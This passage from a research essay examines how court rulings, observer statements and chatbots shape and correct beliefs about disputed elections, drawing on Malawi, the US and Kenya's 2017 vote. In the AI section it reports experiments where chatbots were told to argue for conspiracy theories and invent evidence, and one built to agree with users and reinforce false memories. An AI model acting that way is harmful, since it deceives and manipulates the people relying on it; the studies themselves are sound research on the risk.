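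All these figures measure trust, and none shows whether the 36% who had believed the announced count changed their minds. To find out, researchers would have had to ask the same people before and after February 2020 whether they thought the count was accurate, and compare the answers of each party's supporters.

The European Union had also judged the vote before the court ruled. Polity's *Can electoral reforms deliver credible polls in Malawi* (2025) argues that the EU damaged trust by endorsing the 2019 result too early. That may be true of trust in observers, but trust in the commission had already fallen from 57% in 2014 to 33% in 2017, according to Chunga.

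### Hearing it from your own side

In the United States in 2020, by contrast, courts rejected the claim that the election was stolen. Donald Trump and his allies lost dozens of lawsuits, some before Republican judges. Two years later, 55% of Republicans still told pollsters that Joe Biden had won only through fraud, or that they weren't sure he had won fairly. The rulings did not settle the matter for them, but may still have had some effect. Nobody knows how many Republicans would have doubted the result if the courts had never ruled, or how many had heard much about the rulings.

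Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested what happens when people do read about court rulings. Just before the November 2022 midterms, they divided 3,772 Americans at random into three groups. Everyone read an introduction and four short articles, couldn't skip ahead for ten seconds, and answered a question about each article.

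One group read articles about "credible sources", people who spoke against their own side's interest. The articles described Republican leaders who said Biden had won, Republican judges who rejected Trump's lawsuits, Republican governors who certified Biden's victories, and Trump's attorney general, who said there was no evidence of widespread fraud. A second group got *prebunking*, which gives people accurate information before they meet a false claim, or meet it again. These articles came from the Department of Homeland Security and explained how officials check mail ballots, protect drop boxes, test voting machines and maintain voter lists. They also warned that politically motivated groups were trying to mislead voters. The third group read about sauces and hiking.

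The researchers ran a parallel experiment with 2,949 Brazilians in February 2023, weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress. The credible sources in this experiment included Bolsonaro's eldest son, a former minister and political allies in Congress, although one of the four articles quoted neutral election observers. The prebunking came from Brazil's electoral court, which both runs elections and judges disputes about them.

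| Share who | Control | Credible sources | Prebunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: say Biden was the rightful winner | 72% | 76% | 75% |
| The same, Republicans | 33% | 44% | 39% |
| Brazil: are confident in the 2022 election | 57% | 64% | 63% |
| The same, strongest Bolsonaro supporters | 20% | 29% | 28% |
| Brazil: believe false statements about the election | 29% | 27% | 24% |
| The same, strongest Bolsonaro supporters | 54% | 55% | 40% |

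(The published article puts the figures in the last row in a different order. The order here follows the preprint by Carey and colleagues.)

An 11-point rise among Republicans is large for a few minutes' reading, and it goes against the idea that partisans refuse to listen. Still, more than half of the Republicans who had just read that their own judges and governors accepted Biden's victory did not accept it themselves. The question also doesn't separate two reasons someone could have for calling Biden the "rightful" winner: she may think he got more votes, or she may consider the confirmation by the courts and the states final.

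It is hard to tell how long the change lasted. In December and January, the credible-source articles had no detectable effect on belief that Biden won or on most other measures. Prebunking still lowered estimates of 2020 fraud in December. But the later estimated effects were not measurably smaller than the first ones, and barely half the original sample was left by January. The effect may have faded, or the sample may have become too small to detect it.

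Only one of the four American articles was about judges, and everyone in that group read all four, so this isn't quite a test of court rulings. In Brazil, prebunking did better than credible sources on most measures, which it had not done in the United States. Carey and colleagues suggest this is because the American articles could draw on decided cases and a detailed report by senior Republicans, whereas the Brazilian ones had only statements from the weeks after the vote. If that is the reason, people are persuaded by the work behind a ruling as well as by which side the judge comes from.

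A third experiment, with the 2,030 Americans who were still in the study in January 2023, gave some people the prebunking facts with the warning about misleading claims and others the same facts without it. Among Republicans, belief in false statements about elections fell from 41% to 24% with the warning and to 20% without it. The warning seems to have put some Republicans off. The share of all participants who were confident in the 2022 election hardly moved, at 87% in every group. Most people were already confident, so there was little room for a rise, but the result also fits the idea that correcting facts changes general trust less than it changes belief in those facts.

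### Why fact-checks did worse

An earlier experiment was less encouraging. *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 4,283 Americans shortly after the 2018 midterms. One group saw four real tweets in which Trump and other prominent Republicans alleged fraud, a second saw eight, and a third saw four followed by four fact-checks from the Associated Press, PBS and the New York Times. A comparison group saw tweets unrelated to politics. Everyone then answered up to seven questions about confidence in the election, and the researchers combined the answers into a single score.

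Four tweets lowered confidence by 0.15 standard deviations. With the fact-checks added, confidence was still 0.09 below the comparison group. This suggests the fact-checks reversed a bit more than a third of the drop, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Among Republicans, confidence fell by about 0.18 with or without the fact-checks. The study was too small to detect a modest benefit, so it can't rule one out, but it does show that the fact-checks didn't fully restore confidence, even though people read them straight after the claims.

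The most obvious difference from the later experiments is who was speaking. Many Republicans distrust the news organizations that wrote the fact-checks, and Berlinski and colleagues suggested that Republican officials might do better. The preprint by Carey's team shows that they had this in mind and cites a study by Katherine Clayton and Robb Willer in which Republicans gained more confidence from Republican messengers than from others with a comparable message. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the prebunking articles came from a government department and also worked.

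The amount of information probably matters too. A tweet that says there is no evidence of fraud is close to a bare retraction. An article on how officials check signatures and test machines gives people new information and a reason to think large-scale fraud would be difficult. Participants also had to read the articles properly, which few people would do with a correction in their feed.

The two teams also measured different things. Berlinski's team tested how much a correction could undo the damage from new accusations participants had just read. Carey's team, for ethical reasons, showed participants no uncorrected accusations, and tested whether information could shift the beliefs they already had. Neither experiment gave people an early verdict, left them with it for months and then showed them a ruling. Both also dealt with false claims of fraud, so they provide little evidence about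 how people respond when a court overturns a verdict that the election was fair.

### When the court is under pressure

In the cases so far, the court was the more reliable judge, but Venezuela's tribunal in 2024 probably was not. A ruling is evidence of what happened only to the extent that the court would have ruled differently if the facts had been different.

Suppose a voter thinks an election is equally likely to have been rigged or clean. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that an independent court upholds 90% of clean elections and 20% of rigged ones. If it upholds this one, her odds that it was rigged should fall from 1:1 to 20:90, a probability of 18%. If the president instead controls the court, and it upholds 99% of clean elections and 90% of rigged ones, the same ruling should tell her almost nothing, because her odds should fall only to 90:99, a probability of 48%.

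If the same court annuls the election, her odds that it was rigged should rise to 10:1, or 91%, because the court annuls 10% of rigged elections and 1% of clean ones. That is slightly more than the 89% that an annulment by the independent court would justify. A ruling against the people who have power over the judges is convincing for the same reason as a Republican governor's certification of a Democrat's victory.

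It is hard to know at the time who has that power. In October 2025 an elite army unit in Madagascar joined street protests, and President Andry Rajoelina left the country. The High Constitutional Court then invited the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, to act as head of state. The judges had formally ruled against a sitting president, but soldiers already controlled the capital, and the African Union suspended Madagascar despite the ruling. There would have been little reason to correct a chatbot that had called the takeover a coup.

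Courts that nobody trusts may also get fewer cases. The Financial Express' *Africa's litigated democracy* argues that losing parties turn to judges they believe are independent, but not in countries such as Gabon and Cameroon, where nothing restrains the executive. That is too strong, since the opposition candidate Jean Ping challenged Gabon's 2016 result in the Constitutional Court and lost. The court's decision does not seem to have reassured many people. Akinocho found in Afrobarometer surveys from 2021 to 2023 that only 24% of Gabonese considered their most recent national election largely free and fair, though the question was not about 2016 in particular.

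Malawi may be a poor guide to other countries, because its courts had an unusual record of standing up to presidents. In 2014, the High Court stopped President Joyce Banda from nullifying an election. If Malawians mostly accepted the 2020 ruling, this history may be the main reason, and a similar ruling may have less effect in a country whose judges have never defied those in power.

To judge a court, an outsider can look at whether it has ruled against the government before and whether it shows its evidence. Malawi's judges let radio stations broadcast six months of hearings and explained their ruling at length, so supporters of the losing side can check it for themselves. Venezuela's tribunal upheld Maduro's victory without publishing the tally sheets that could have proved it, which leaves his opponents to take the ruling on trust.

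## What happened to observers' early statements on Kenya's 2017 election?

Election observers publish their assessments, whereas nobody can look up what chatbots told voters during a disputed election. Observers are teams, often from abroad, that a country invites to watch a vote and report on how well officials ran it. In Kenya in August 2017, several teams issued cautious statements two days after the vote. Journalists and politicians repeated the statements but left out much of the caution. Three weeks later, the Supreme Court annulled the election.

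### The statements of 10 August

Kenyans voted on 8 August. President Uhuru Kenyatta was seeking a second term against Raila Odinga, whom he had beaten in 2013. At each of the 40,883 polling stations, staff counted the ballots and wrote the totals on a paper form. They had to send the totals and a scan of the form electronically, so that others could check the totals against the form. On election night, about a quarter of the scans did not arrive. The next day Odinga said that hackers had got into the system and the published figures were fake. The electoral commission replied that someone had tried to hack the system and failed. Many Kenyans were afraid of what might follow, because more than 1,100 people had died in the violence after the disputed 2007 election.

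The observers issued their statements on 10 August, while officials were still adding up the results. In its *Preliminary Statement* (2017), the EU Election Observation Mission rated voting positively in 94% of the 631 polling stations it had visited and reported "no signs of centralised or localised manipulation". It added that its final assessment would also consider the tallying and any petitions. The Carter Center (2017), which had sent a mission under former US secretary of state John Kerry, wrote that it was "currently unable to provide an overall assessment". The National Democratic Institute (2017), an American organization that supports elections abroad, stressed that its statement was "preliminary in nature". In *Kenyan elections "credible, fair and inclusive"* (2017), the Commonwealth's observers also confined their praise to the polling stations.

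| Mission | What it praised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| EU Election Observation Mission | Voting and counting at polling stations | Tallying, acceptance of the results, petitions |
| Carter Center | Voting and counting, and the paper forms as a means of checking results | Any overall assessment (it called electronic transmission unreliable) |
| National Democratic Institute | "Credible election processes" on 8 August | Official results, legal challenges |
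| The Commonwealth | Opening, voting, closing and counting at polling stations | The collation of results |

In the Carter Center's *Communique Following the Post-election Meeting* (2017), the heads of nine missions, including these four, reminded everyone that "the electoral process is still ongoing" and called tallying a critical part of it.

### What the headlines kept

Wairimu (2017), in *Kenya election was fair, no sign of manipulation*, reported the statements for Kenya's Star newspaper that same day. The second half of the headline applied an EU finding about voting to the election as a whole. Euronews' *Kenya election 'credible' foreign observers say* (2017) and the BBC's *Kenya election 2017* (2017), whose full headline said the African Union and Commonwealth had called the poll credible, also extended findings about voting to the whole election. On 11 August, Africanews (2017) reported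 that the nine missions had called the elections "free, fair and transparent", a judgment that does not appear in their joint text.

News articles often included the observers' caveats lower down. Wairimu and the British newspaper The Independent both mentioned that the EU would evaluate the tallying later, so anyone who finished either article could have learned the main limit on the observers' findings. Several large news organizations put the praise at the top and the caveat lower down or nowhere, but these few examples don't show what share of the coverage left the limits out.

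The observers themselves did some of the simplifying. John Mahama, who led the Commonwealth group, concluded in writing that the process "at the polling stations" was credible, transparent and inclusive. At his press conference, according to the BBC, he said that "the election" had been transparent and credible. The headline on The Commonwealth's own website changed "transparent" to "fair". The published versions of Mahama's judgment ranged from a finding about one stage to something close to a verdict on the whole election.

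*Kenyan People Made their Voices Heard in Peaceful, Credible Elections*, the National Democratic Institute's press release about its own statement, calls the statement preliminary and mentions the unfinished tally, but omits the statement's paragraph stressing that official results and legal challenges were still to come. The East African Community's mission may have given the press what it wanted, since Wairimu reported that its observers called the vote free and fair.

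The commission declared Kenyatta the winner on 11 August, by 8,203,290 votes to 6,762,224. He said afterwards that observers had ensured a "free, fair and credible election", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Incumbent Uhuru Kenyatta declared winner in Kenyan polls, opposition rejects result* (2017). Three days later, a headline in Kenya's Daily Nation said the opposition faulted the observers for giving the polls a clean bill of health. Neither side had much reason to mention the observers' caveats, because Kenyatta wanted an endorsement he could cite and Odinga's camp wanted one it could condemn. At least one blog did mention them. AfriCommons' *What Carter Center actually said in Preliminary Statement* (2017) quoted the center's sentence about being unable to give an overall assessment.

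### The petition and the annulment

Odinga and his running mate petitioned the Supreme Court on 18 August, the last day allowed, working from incomplete records. On 19 August, the results forms for 7% of the 1,558 polling stations in the EU observers' random sample were still not online. The commission reportedly finished posting the forms on 25 August, a week after the petition deadline.

The judges could demand evidence that no observer had seen. According to the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Judgment* (2017), they ordered the commission to give the petitioners access to its results forms and some information about its computer system, supervised by the court's registrar and two technical experts. The commission complied only in part. The EU mission later reported that the commission refused access to its cloud servers and handed over data it had already downloaded instead of giving direct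 access to the logs. The observers had never claimed such powers. In Reuters' *No signs of manipulation of Kenya vote* (2017), Marietje Schaake, who led the EU mission, said observers had neither "the mandate or the access" to investigate the hacking claim. The article's headline again left out that the finding covered only voting.

On 1 September the court annulled the election by four votes to two. In the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Determination of Petition Without Reasons* (2017), the majority held that the commission had not run the election in line with the constitution. They considered the irregularities serious enough to undermine the whole election. The only fault they specified that day was in the transmission of results, and they said details would follow. They found no evidence of misconduct by Kenyatta and didn't declare Odinga the winner. They ordered a new vote within 60 days.

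This ruling contradicted the headline "Kenya election was fair", but not the EU's finding that voting had gone well in the places its observers visited.

Both dissenting judges mentioned the observers. In Horn Affairs' *Text of Kenyan Supreme Court ruling on Presidential election* (2017), Justice Ojwang writes that the electoral process had every important merit, "as all the observers publicly acknowledge". But the Carter Center had publicly called part of that process unreliable. Justice Ndung'u was more careful and limited the observers' praise to the day of voting. Both judges dissented mainly because they thought the petitioners' evidence was too weak, but Ojwang's sentence shows that the simplified version of the observers' statements had reached the country's highest court.

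The observers then had to explain that they had not given the approval people remembered. On 6 September Schaake published an article in the Star titled "We Didn't 'Okay' Kenyan Polls". Around the same time, Corey-Boulet's *Defying Observers, Kenya Court Says August Election Was Too Flawed to Stand* still listed the EU, the African Union and the Carter Center among the observers "endorsing" the election.

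In its *Interim Statement* (2017), issued on 14 September, the EU Election Observation Mission pointed out that its August findings covered the election only up to the counting of ballots. It had since learned that some scans were missing partly because of a design fault. Where the signal was poor, the software offered to send the totals without the form, and staff who accepted could not send the form afterwards. In the sample of forms, 2.3% had signs of arithmetical anomalies and 3% had altered figures, with no obvious advantage to either candidate. Those figures gave little support to the view that the annulment meant Kenyatta had stolen the election.

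The mission also promised to communicate more clearly and said it might time its next statement differently. After Kenya voted again on 26 October, the EU Election Observation Mission waited five days instead of two to issue its *Preliminary Statement* (2017). The second election doesn't show whether waiting helped, because the circumstances were so different. Many of Odinga's supporters stayed home, and Kenyatta won 98% of the vote on a turnout of about 38%, according to the Carter Center.

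### Were the observers to blame?

Molony and Macdonald (2019), in *Re-evaluating international observation of Kenya's 2017 elections*, defend the observers against the charge that they had declared the election free and fair. They argue that the preliminary statements withheld a final verdict and did not comment on the tallying, where the problems emerged. The statements lost their complexity as they spread, which Molony and Macdonald attribute to the media and to public expectations of observers. They think it would be fairer to criticize how observers communicate, including when they choose to speak.

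Macdonald and Molony's later study, *Media Representations of Election Observation in Africa*, helps to explain how this happens. The research team interviewed 37 journalists and editors in Zambia, the Gambia and Kenya around elections in 2021 and 2022, and attended the observers' press conferences. Reporters wanted a yes-or-no verdict, and in all three countries they asked some missions why they had not given one or how their findings would translate into one. Chief observers sometimes slipped into saying "free and fair" when they departed from their scripts. Editors often assigned reporters who normally covered other subjects, such as sports. The final reports, which observers write with far more evidence, got less attention than the early statements because the public had moved on.

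The documents support the defense on the verdict, since the EU and the Carter Center plainly declined to give one. But the defense is too generous about the tallying. The EU's observers wrote on 10 August that the commission had "demonstrated its commitment to transparency in the results process", when nearly 11,000 forms were missing from its website. They also reported that polling staff transmitted the results properly in almost all cases, based on the 44 stations where they watched the close of voting. In September they wrote that the lack of detailed results had "compromised independent scrutiny". The early passages were misleading even without being distorted, because they praised the part of the process that the court later faulted.

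The Elephant (2017), a Kenyan publication, complained that the missions had written their reports just two days after voting ended. Quartz Africa (2017) objected that observers never saw how the results were transmitted and accepted the commission's promise to verify them. The EU's observers did watch staff press "send" in a few dozen places, but they could not see what happened to the data next. The missions replied that they had no access to the digital systems, according to Devex's *Did international monitors get it wrong on the Kenyan election*. That is a fair excuse for not detecting a problem, but it does not justify praising the system.

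The critics' strongest point is that the observers chose to praise the voting, when on 10 August hardly anyone was arguing about whether voters had queued peacefully. Odinga was disputing the figures coming out of the computers. Many people naturally took the praise as a reply to him, however carefully the missions had limited it.

Calls for the losers to concede made this worse. Schaake said that candidates "must accept that not winning is a natural part of a democratic competition", although she also told them to take any irregularities to court. In Reuters' *Kerry says Kenya election candidates with complaint 'must follow process'* (2017), Kerry recalls losing the 2004 US presidential election and says "you have got to get over it and move on". He added that he didn't mean any particular candidate, and that Kenyatta would have to give up power if he lost. But Kenyatta was 1.4 million votes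 ahead in the provisional count, so advice for the loser could only sound like advice for Odinga.

Schaake blamed journalists for wanting "one answer to one question", according to The Independent (Uganda). The same article quotes Jeffrey Smith, who runs an American pro-democracy group, as saying that observers put "a stamp of approval" on flawed elections.

The case suggests that careful wording is easily lost when other people repeat a statement. Mahama's group put its caveat, "at the polling stations", in the same sentence as its praise, but the caveat was still dropped. The EU's caveat might therefore have been lost even if it had been in the same sentence as the EU's praise. Experiments on hedges are a better guide to which wording survives, because the missions' statements in Kenya differed from one another in several ways at once.

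### Did the statements change anyone's mind?

The documents show what observers wrote and how others interpreted it, but not how it affected what Kenyans believed. As in Malawi, measuring that effect would require interviews with the same people before and after the statements, or a comparison group that never saw the headlines. Molony and Macdonald's interviews and press reports cannot replace either. Many Kenyans had probably made up their minds before any observer spoke, since Odinga had rejected the figures the day before and his supporters were already protesting.

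Later interviews hint that the statements reached fewer people than the controversy implies. The Conversation's *Election observers are important for democracy* reports that few of the 520 citizens interviewed in the same three countries had heard the observers' preliminary statements when they came out. Before the 2022 election, the researchers asked 120 Kenyans how well observers had done in the past, and only one mentioned the 2017 dispute. The rest may have forgotten the dispute or never heard of it. They may also have forgotten the observers but kept a belief about the election that the headlines had helped to form.

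The case is also well known only because the court annulled the result. If the judges had upheld it, the same headlines would have passed as accurate, and few people would have checked them against the statements. The case therefore shows that this kind of simplification can happen, but not how often it does harm. *Blaming the Refs* (Özkaraca and Pratt, 2026) reports an experiment in which Kenyan citizens judge a disputed election after reading a critical observer report and a randomly assigned government rebuttal. That design can measure effects on belief, which the 2017 record cannot, but it involves criticism that a government disputes, whereas the observers in 2017 gave praise that a court undercut.

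A chatbot on the night of a disputed election would be in much the same position as the observers on 10 August. People want a yes or a no before the tallying is over, and the chatbot can't inspect the servers either. One difference is that the person who asks can read the whole answer, including its hedges, and can ask what "credible" covers. The company can also change the answer the same day, at least for those who ask later. But the person who asked may leave out the hedges and tell a friend that the chatbot called the election fair. The chatbot may also lose the observers' caveats itself. If one had searched the web on 10 August 2017, it would have found the headlines alongside the statements, and might have left the caveats out of its answer.

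## Is a belief that came from an AI harder or easier to correct?

Most experiments on the continued influence effect give everyone the same short messages to read. In a conversation with a chatbot, people can raise their own doubts and get a reply to each one. This might make a mistaken verdict harder to correct, since the user has already heard answers to her objections. But a correction from a chatbot might also work better than usual, because the chatbot can address her particular reasons for believing the verdict.

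### Beliefs that a chatbot raised and then lowered

The most encouraging results come from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports four online experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. A chatbot then argued for the theory with a random half of them and against it with the rest, typically for five to ten minutes. In every experiment except the third, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

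| Study | Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

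Study 4 also included GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the other models were about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them.

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then received a correction in two steps. They first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. In Study 1 their belief fell by 19.2 points, from about 69 to about 49, and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In Study 2 it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 below that level. The correction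 also reversed the effect in Study 4. One participant in Study 2 was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behavior. Her confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the second.

These results seem to contradict the continued influence effect, since the corrected claims apparently kept less than no influence.

### Did nothing really remain?

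Costello and colleagues had no group that skipped the conversations, so they compared participants' answers with their own earlier ones. That comparison can mislead because, in the second conversation, the chatbot both withdrew what it had said in the first and gave people reasons to doubt a theory they had half believed. Such reasons lower belief even in people whom no chatbot has misled.

A comparison with the other half of the sample gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In Study 1, people who heard only the arguments against their theory finished 12.1 points below their starting point, while people who heard the case for it and then the correction finished 5.8 points below. The gap of about six points is nearly half of what the first conversation had added. In Study 2, the gap is almost ten points, or about four-fifths of what the first conversation had added.

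Those gaps may overstate the residual influence. The chatbot that argued against a theory could make its strongest case and even invent evidence, whereas the correcting chatbot had to rebut earlier claims, so some of the gap may reflect a weaker argument. To check this, the researchers would have had to give the same corrective arguments to people who had never heard the case for the theory. Still, a belief can end below its starting point while some of the original claim's influence survives. For example, a recount can reassure a voter who still gives some weight to forged tally sheets.

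### What made the correction so strong

Even if something remained, the correction worked much better than the retractions in the warehouse fire experiments. One likely reason is that it supplied specific counter-evidence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research by Costello's group in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories when it gave facts against them, but not when it tried to persuade people without such facts.

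Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a more ordinary correction of AI-written material in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Participants read a misleading article, mostly written by ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. In the second of two experiments, with 620 Americans, one group read a warning before the article that AI tools can be biased and invent evidence. Another group read a 77-word debunking after the article, which said that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and listed a few criticisms of the theory. A third group read both the warning and the debunking.

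| What people read besides the article | Share of the article's effect that it removed |
|---|---|
| Warning about AI, beforehand | 30%, which could be chance |
| Debunking, afterwards | 43% |
| Both | 76% |

(These shares follow from the test statistics that Spearing and colleagues report, assuming groups of equal size.)

The brief debunking left more than half of the article's influence in place, which is the usual continued influence effect. After both messages, a quarter of the influence remained, but this could not be distinguished from zero. A general warning lowered people's trust in AI but did not clearly protect them from this article, perhaps because they knew too little economics to see what was wrong with it. In the first experiment, ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect.

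The two-step correction in the conspiracy experiments also attacked both the source and its claims, and did so at greater length. It is less clear how much it matters whether people are told that the source deceived them. Spearing and colleagues cite *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that exposing a source's conflict of interest or poor record reduces reliance on what it said. They also cite a study by Connor Desai and Reimers in which a correction worked equally well whether it blamed deliberate deception or an honest mistake. The second result, if right, would help a company whose chatbot misjudged an election in good faith, because the company can truthfully admit only to a mistake.

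A mistaken early verdict may also contain no false statements to rebut. In Study 1, about a quarter of the checkable claims that the chatbot made for a conspiracy theory were plainly false, so the second chatbot had obvious errors to correct. On the night of an election that a court later annuls, it may be true that observers praised the voting, that the commission has published results and that nobody has proved fraud. The error is in what someone concludes from those facts. Study 3 suggests that accurate statements can mislead people in this way, since the chatbot still raised belief a little when it had to argue accurately. Correcting such a verdict would mean explaining what the true statements left out.

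The conditions favored correction in other ways. Participants had to go through the correction to finish the study. It came minutes after the claim, and they gave their last rating immediately afterward. No one followed up weeks later to see whether belief had risen again. A 2024 experiment by Costello and two co-authors gives some reason for optimism, because AI conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. But those participants had not first heard a chatbot argue the other side.

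Costello and colleagues also found that private belief and public statements can change differently. In Study 4, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after talking with a chatbot and said how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory, the share willing to post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, the share rose by only about nine points, which could have been chance. People may hesitate to repeat a conspiracy theory they have come to half believe. They would probably feel less embarrassed about telling a friend that an election was fair.

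### False memories

A conversation can also change what people think they remember. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent security video of a store robbery. Some then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which included a false detail, such as a car when the robbers had arrived on foot. The questions came from a written survey, a chatbot that followed a fixed script, or a chatbot that could generate its own replies. The researchers instructed the last chatbot to agree with people's answers, and it praised and elaborated on their mistakes. A comparison group got no questions at this stage.

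| Who asked the misleading questions | False memories out of five, same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that generated replies | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The generated replies led to the most false memories, and these did not fade within a week. The gap between people who received those replies and the comparison group narrowed from about 1.3 to 0.8, because people in the comparison group, who had never been given the false details, began to make similar errors.

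*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with text, which is closer to how people follow politics. Its 180 participants read an article, and those who then discussed it with a misleading chatbot had more false recollections than those who read a misleading summary.

Chan's team did not try to correct anyone, so the experiment does not show that such memories are harder to remove than other errors. There is some reason to expect that they are, because a voter who believes she saw footage of soldiers carrying off ballot boxes thinks she has evidence of her own. Learning that the chatbot was wrong gives her no obvious reason to doubt what she remembers seeing. This risk mainly affects people who have watched a clip or read a report and then ask a chatbot about it. It also depends on the chatbot agreeing with them, as the one in the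 robbery experiment was designed to do.

### How much survives until a court rules

Courts take weeks or months to rule. Experiments on political persuasion suggest that much of an early verdict's influence would fade before anyone corrects the verdict.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study led by Kobi Hackenburg, British adults discussed political issues with chatbots that tried to change their minds. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's arguments for immigration still had an effect after five weeks. The effect was about as large as that of a video chosen because it had been persuasive in earlier research.

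*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Chatbots, ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers argued for positions on British policy in text conversations. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade answered questions again. The chatbots' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

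Kenya's Supreme Court ruled on the 2017 election about three and a half weeks after the vote, while Malawi's Constitutional Court took more than eight months. If an early verdict's effect fades at the rate these experiments found, roughly two-fifths of it would remain after a delay like Kenya's and perhaps a seventh after one like Malawi's. In a slow case like Malawi's, this fading would reduce the effect more than most corrections do.

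That estimate could easily be too low. The experiments measured opinions on policy, where people already have views and keep hearing the other side. A verdict on an event can become part of a person's account of what happened, and months of news coverage may keep reminding her of it. If she joined a protest or quarreled with her brother because of the verdict, she has more reason to hold on to it. The average of 1.9 points could also come from a few people who changed their minds for good, while most returned to where they started.

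Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at why the chatbots were more persuasive, and found no sign that people deferred to them because they were machines. The chatbots' replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People's views tended to shift more in conversations with more factual claims, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

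Spearing's team also found that their misleading article influenced people about equally whether the byline named ChatGPT or a man called Alex Kennedy. Neither result quite shows whether an AI's error is harder to correct than a person's, because the team tested the debunking only on the version with ChatGPT's name. But the results suggest that an early AI verdict is persuasive mainly because it comes with a lot of apparent evidence, and a detailed correction could have the same advantage.

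### AI-written prebunking in the 2024 US election

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) used AI to prebunk rumors during the 2024 US election. They surveyed 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November. About nine in ten talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the rest read an article written by GPT-4o. A random part of each group got material explaining what was wrong with two rumors, either about non-citizens voting or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. The others got neutral material, such as help making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumors. From 11 to 15 November, after Donald Trump had won, 4,385 of the voters answered the questions again.

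| Effect of prebunking (0–10 scales) | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the rumors | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Agreement with the rumors on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08, which could be chance |

The effects are small. About 60% of the drop in agreement with the rumors remained after the election, with a wide margin of error. The immediate drop was almost the same for Democrats, independents and Republicans. Surprisingly, people also became more skeptical of rumors that their material had not covered. The chatbot reduced belief in rumors about as much as the article did, although the article group was too small to reveal a modest difference.

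Prebunking's effect on confidence in the count was harder to detect after the election because the result also changed people's confidence. Once Trump had won, Republicans' confidence rose by about a full point relative to other voters, several times the effect of prebunking. Carey and colleagues had seen signs of the same gap between specific beliefs and general trust in their American experiments. A court ruling that overturns an election also changes who has won, or at least who might. The ruling could therefore affect trust far more than anything a chatbot says about it, and in opposite directions for winners and losers.

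A correction that works once may not make people better at spotting the next false claim. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news pictures and headlines were real. Discussing an item with a chatbot raised their accuracy on it by about 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items alone straight after the discussions, they did 15.3 points worse in the fourth week than in the first session, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Tiredness could explain part of this decline, since their accuracy at the start of each session fell by less than half as much, and that smaller fall could have been chance. The study also had no comparison group that never used the chatbot. Because the analysis left out items people had seen before, it does not show how long the corrected judgments lasted.

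### Corrections from an AI and from a person

People seem to accept a correction from an AI about as readily as one from a person, at least on topics other than elections. In *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation*, Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025) showed American parents a Reddit-like page with a false claim that a vaccine causes autoimmune disease, followed by the same correction from either an account labeled "AI_checker" or an ordinary user. Parents who saw the AI's correction ended up with more accurate beliefs than parents who had seen nothing, while those who saw the user's correction did not. That alone doesn't prove that the AI did better than the user, and an earlier experiment by two members of the team had found a bot and a person equally effective. Many parents couldn't say afterwards whether the AI or the user had posted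 the correction.

More worryingly, once another user replied with a second false claim, no correction left parents better informed than those who had seen nothing, whoever it came from and even if it answered the new claim directly. This matters for a disputed election because new allegations appear every day.

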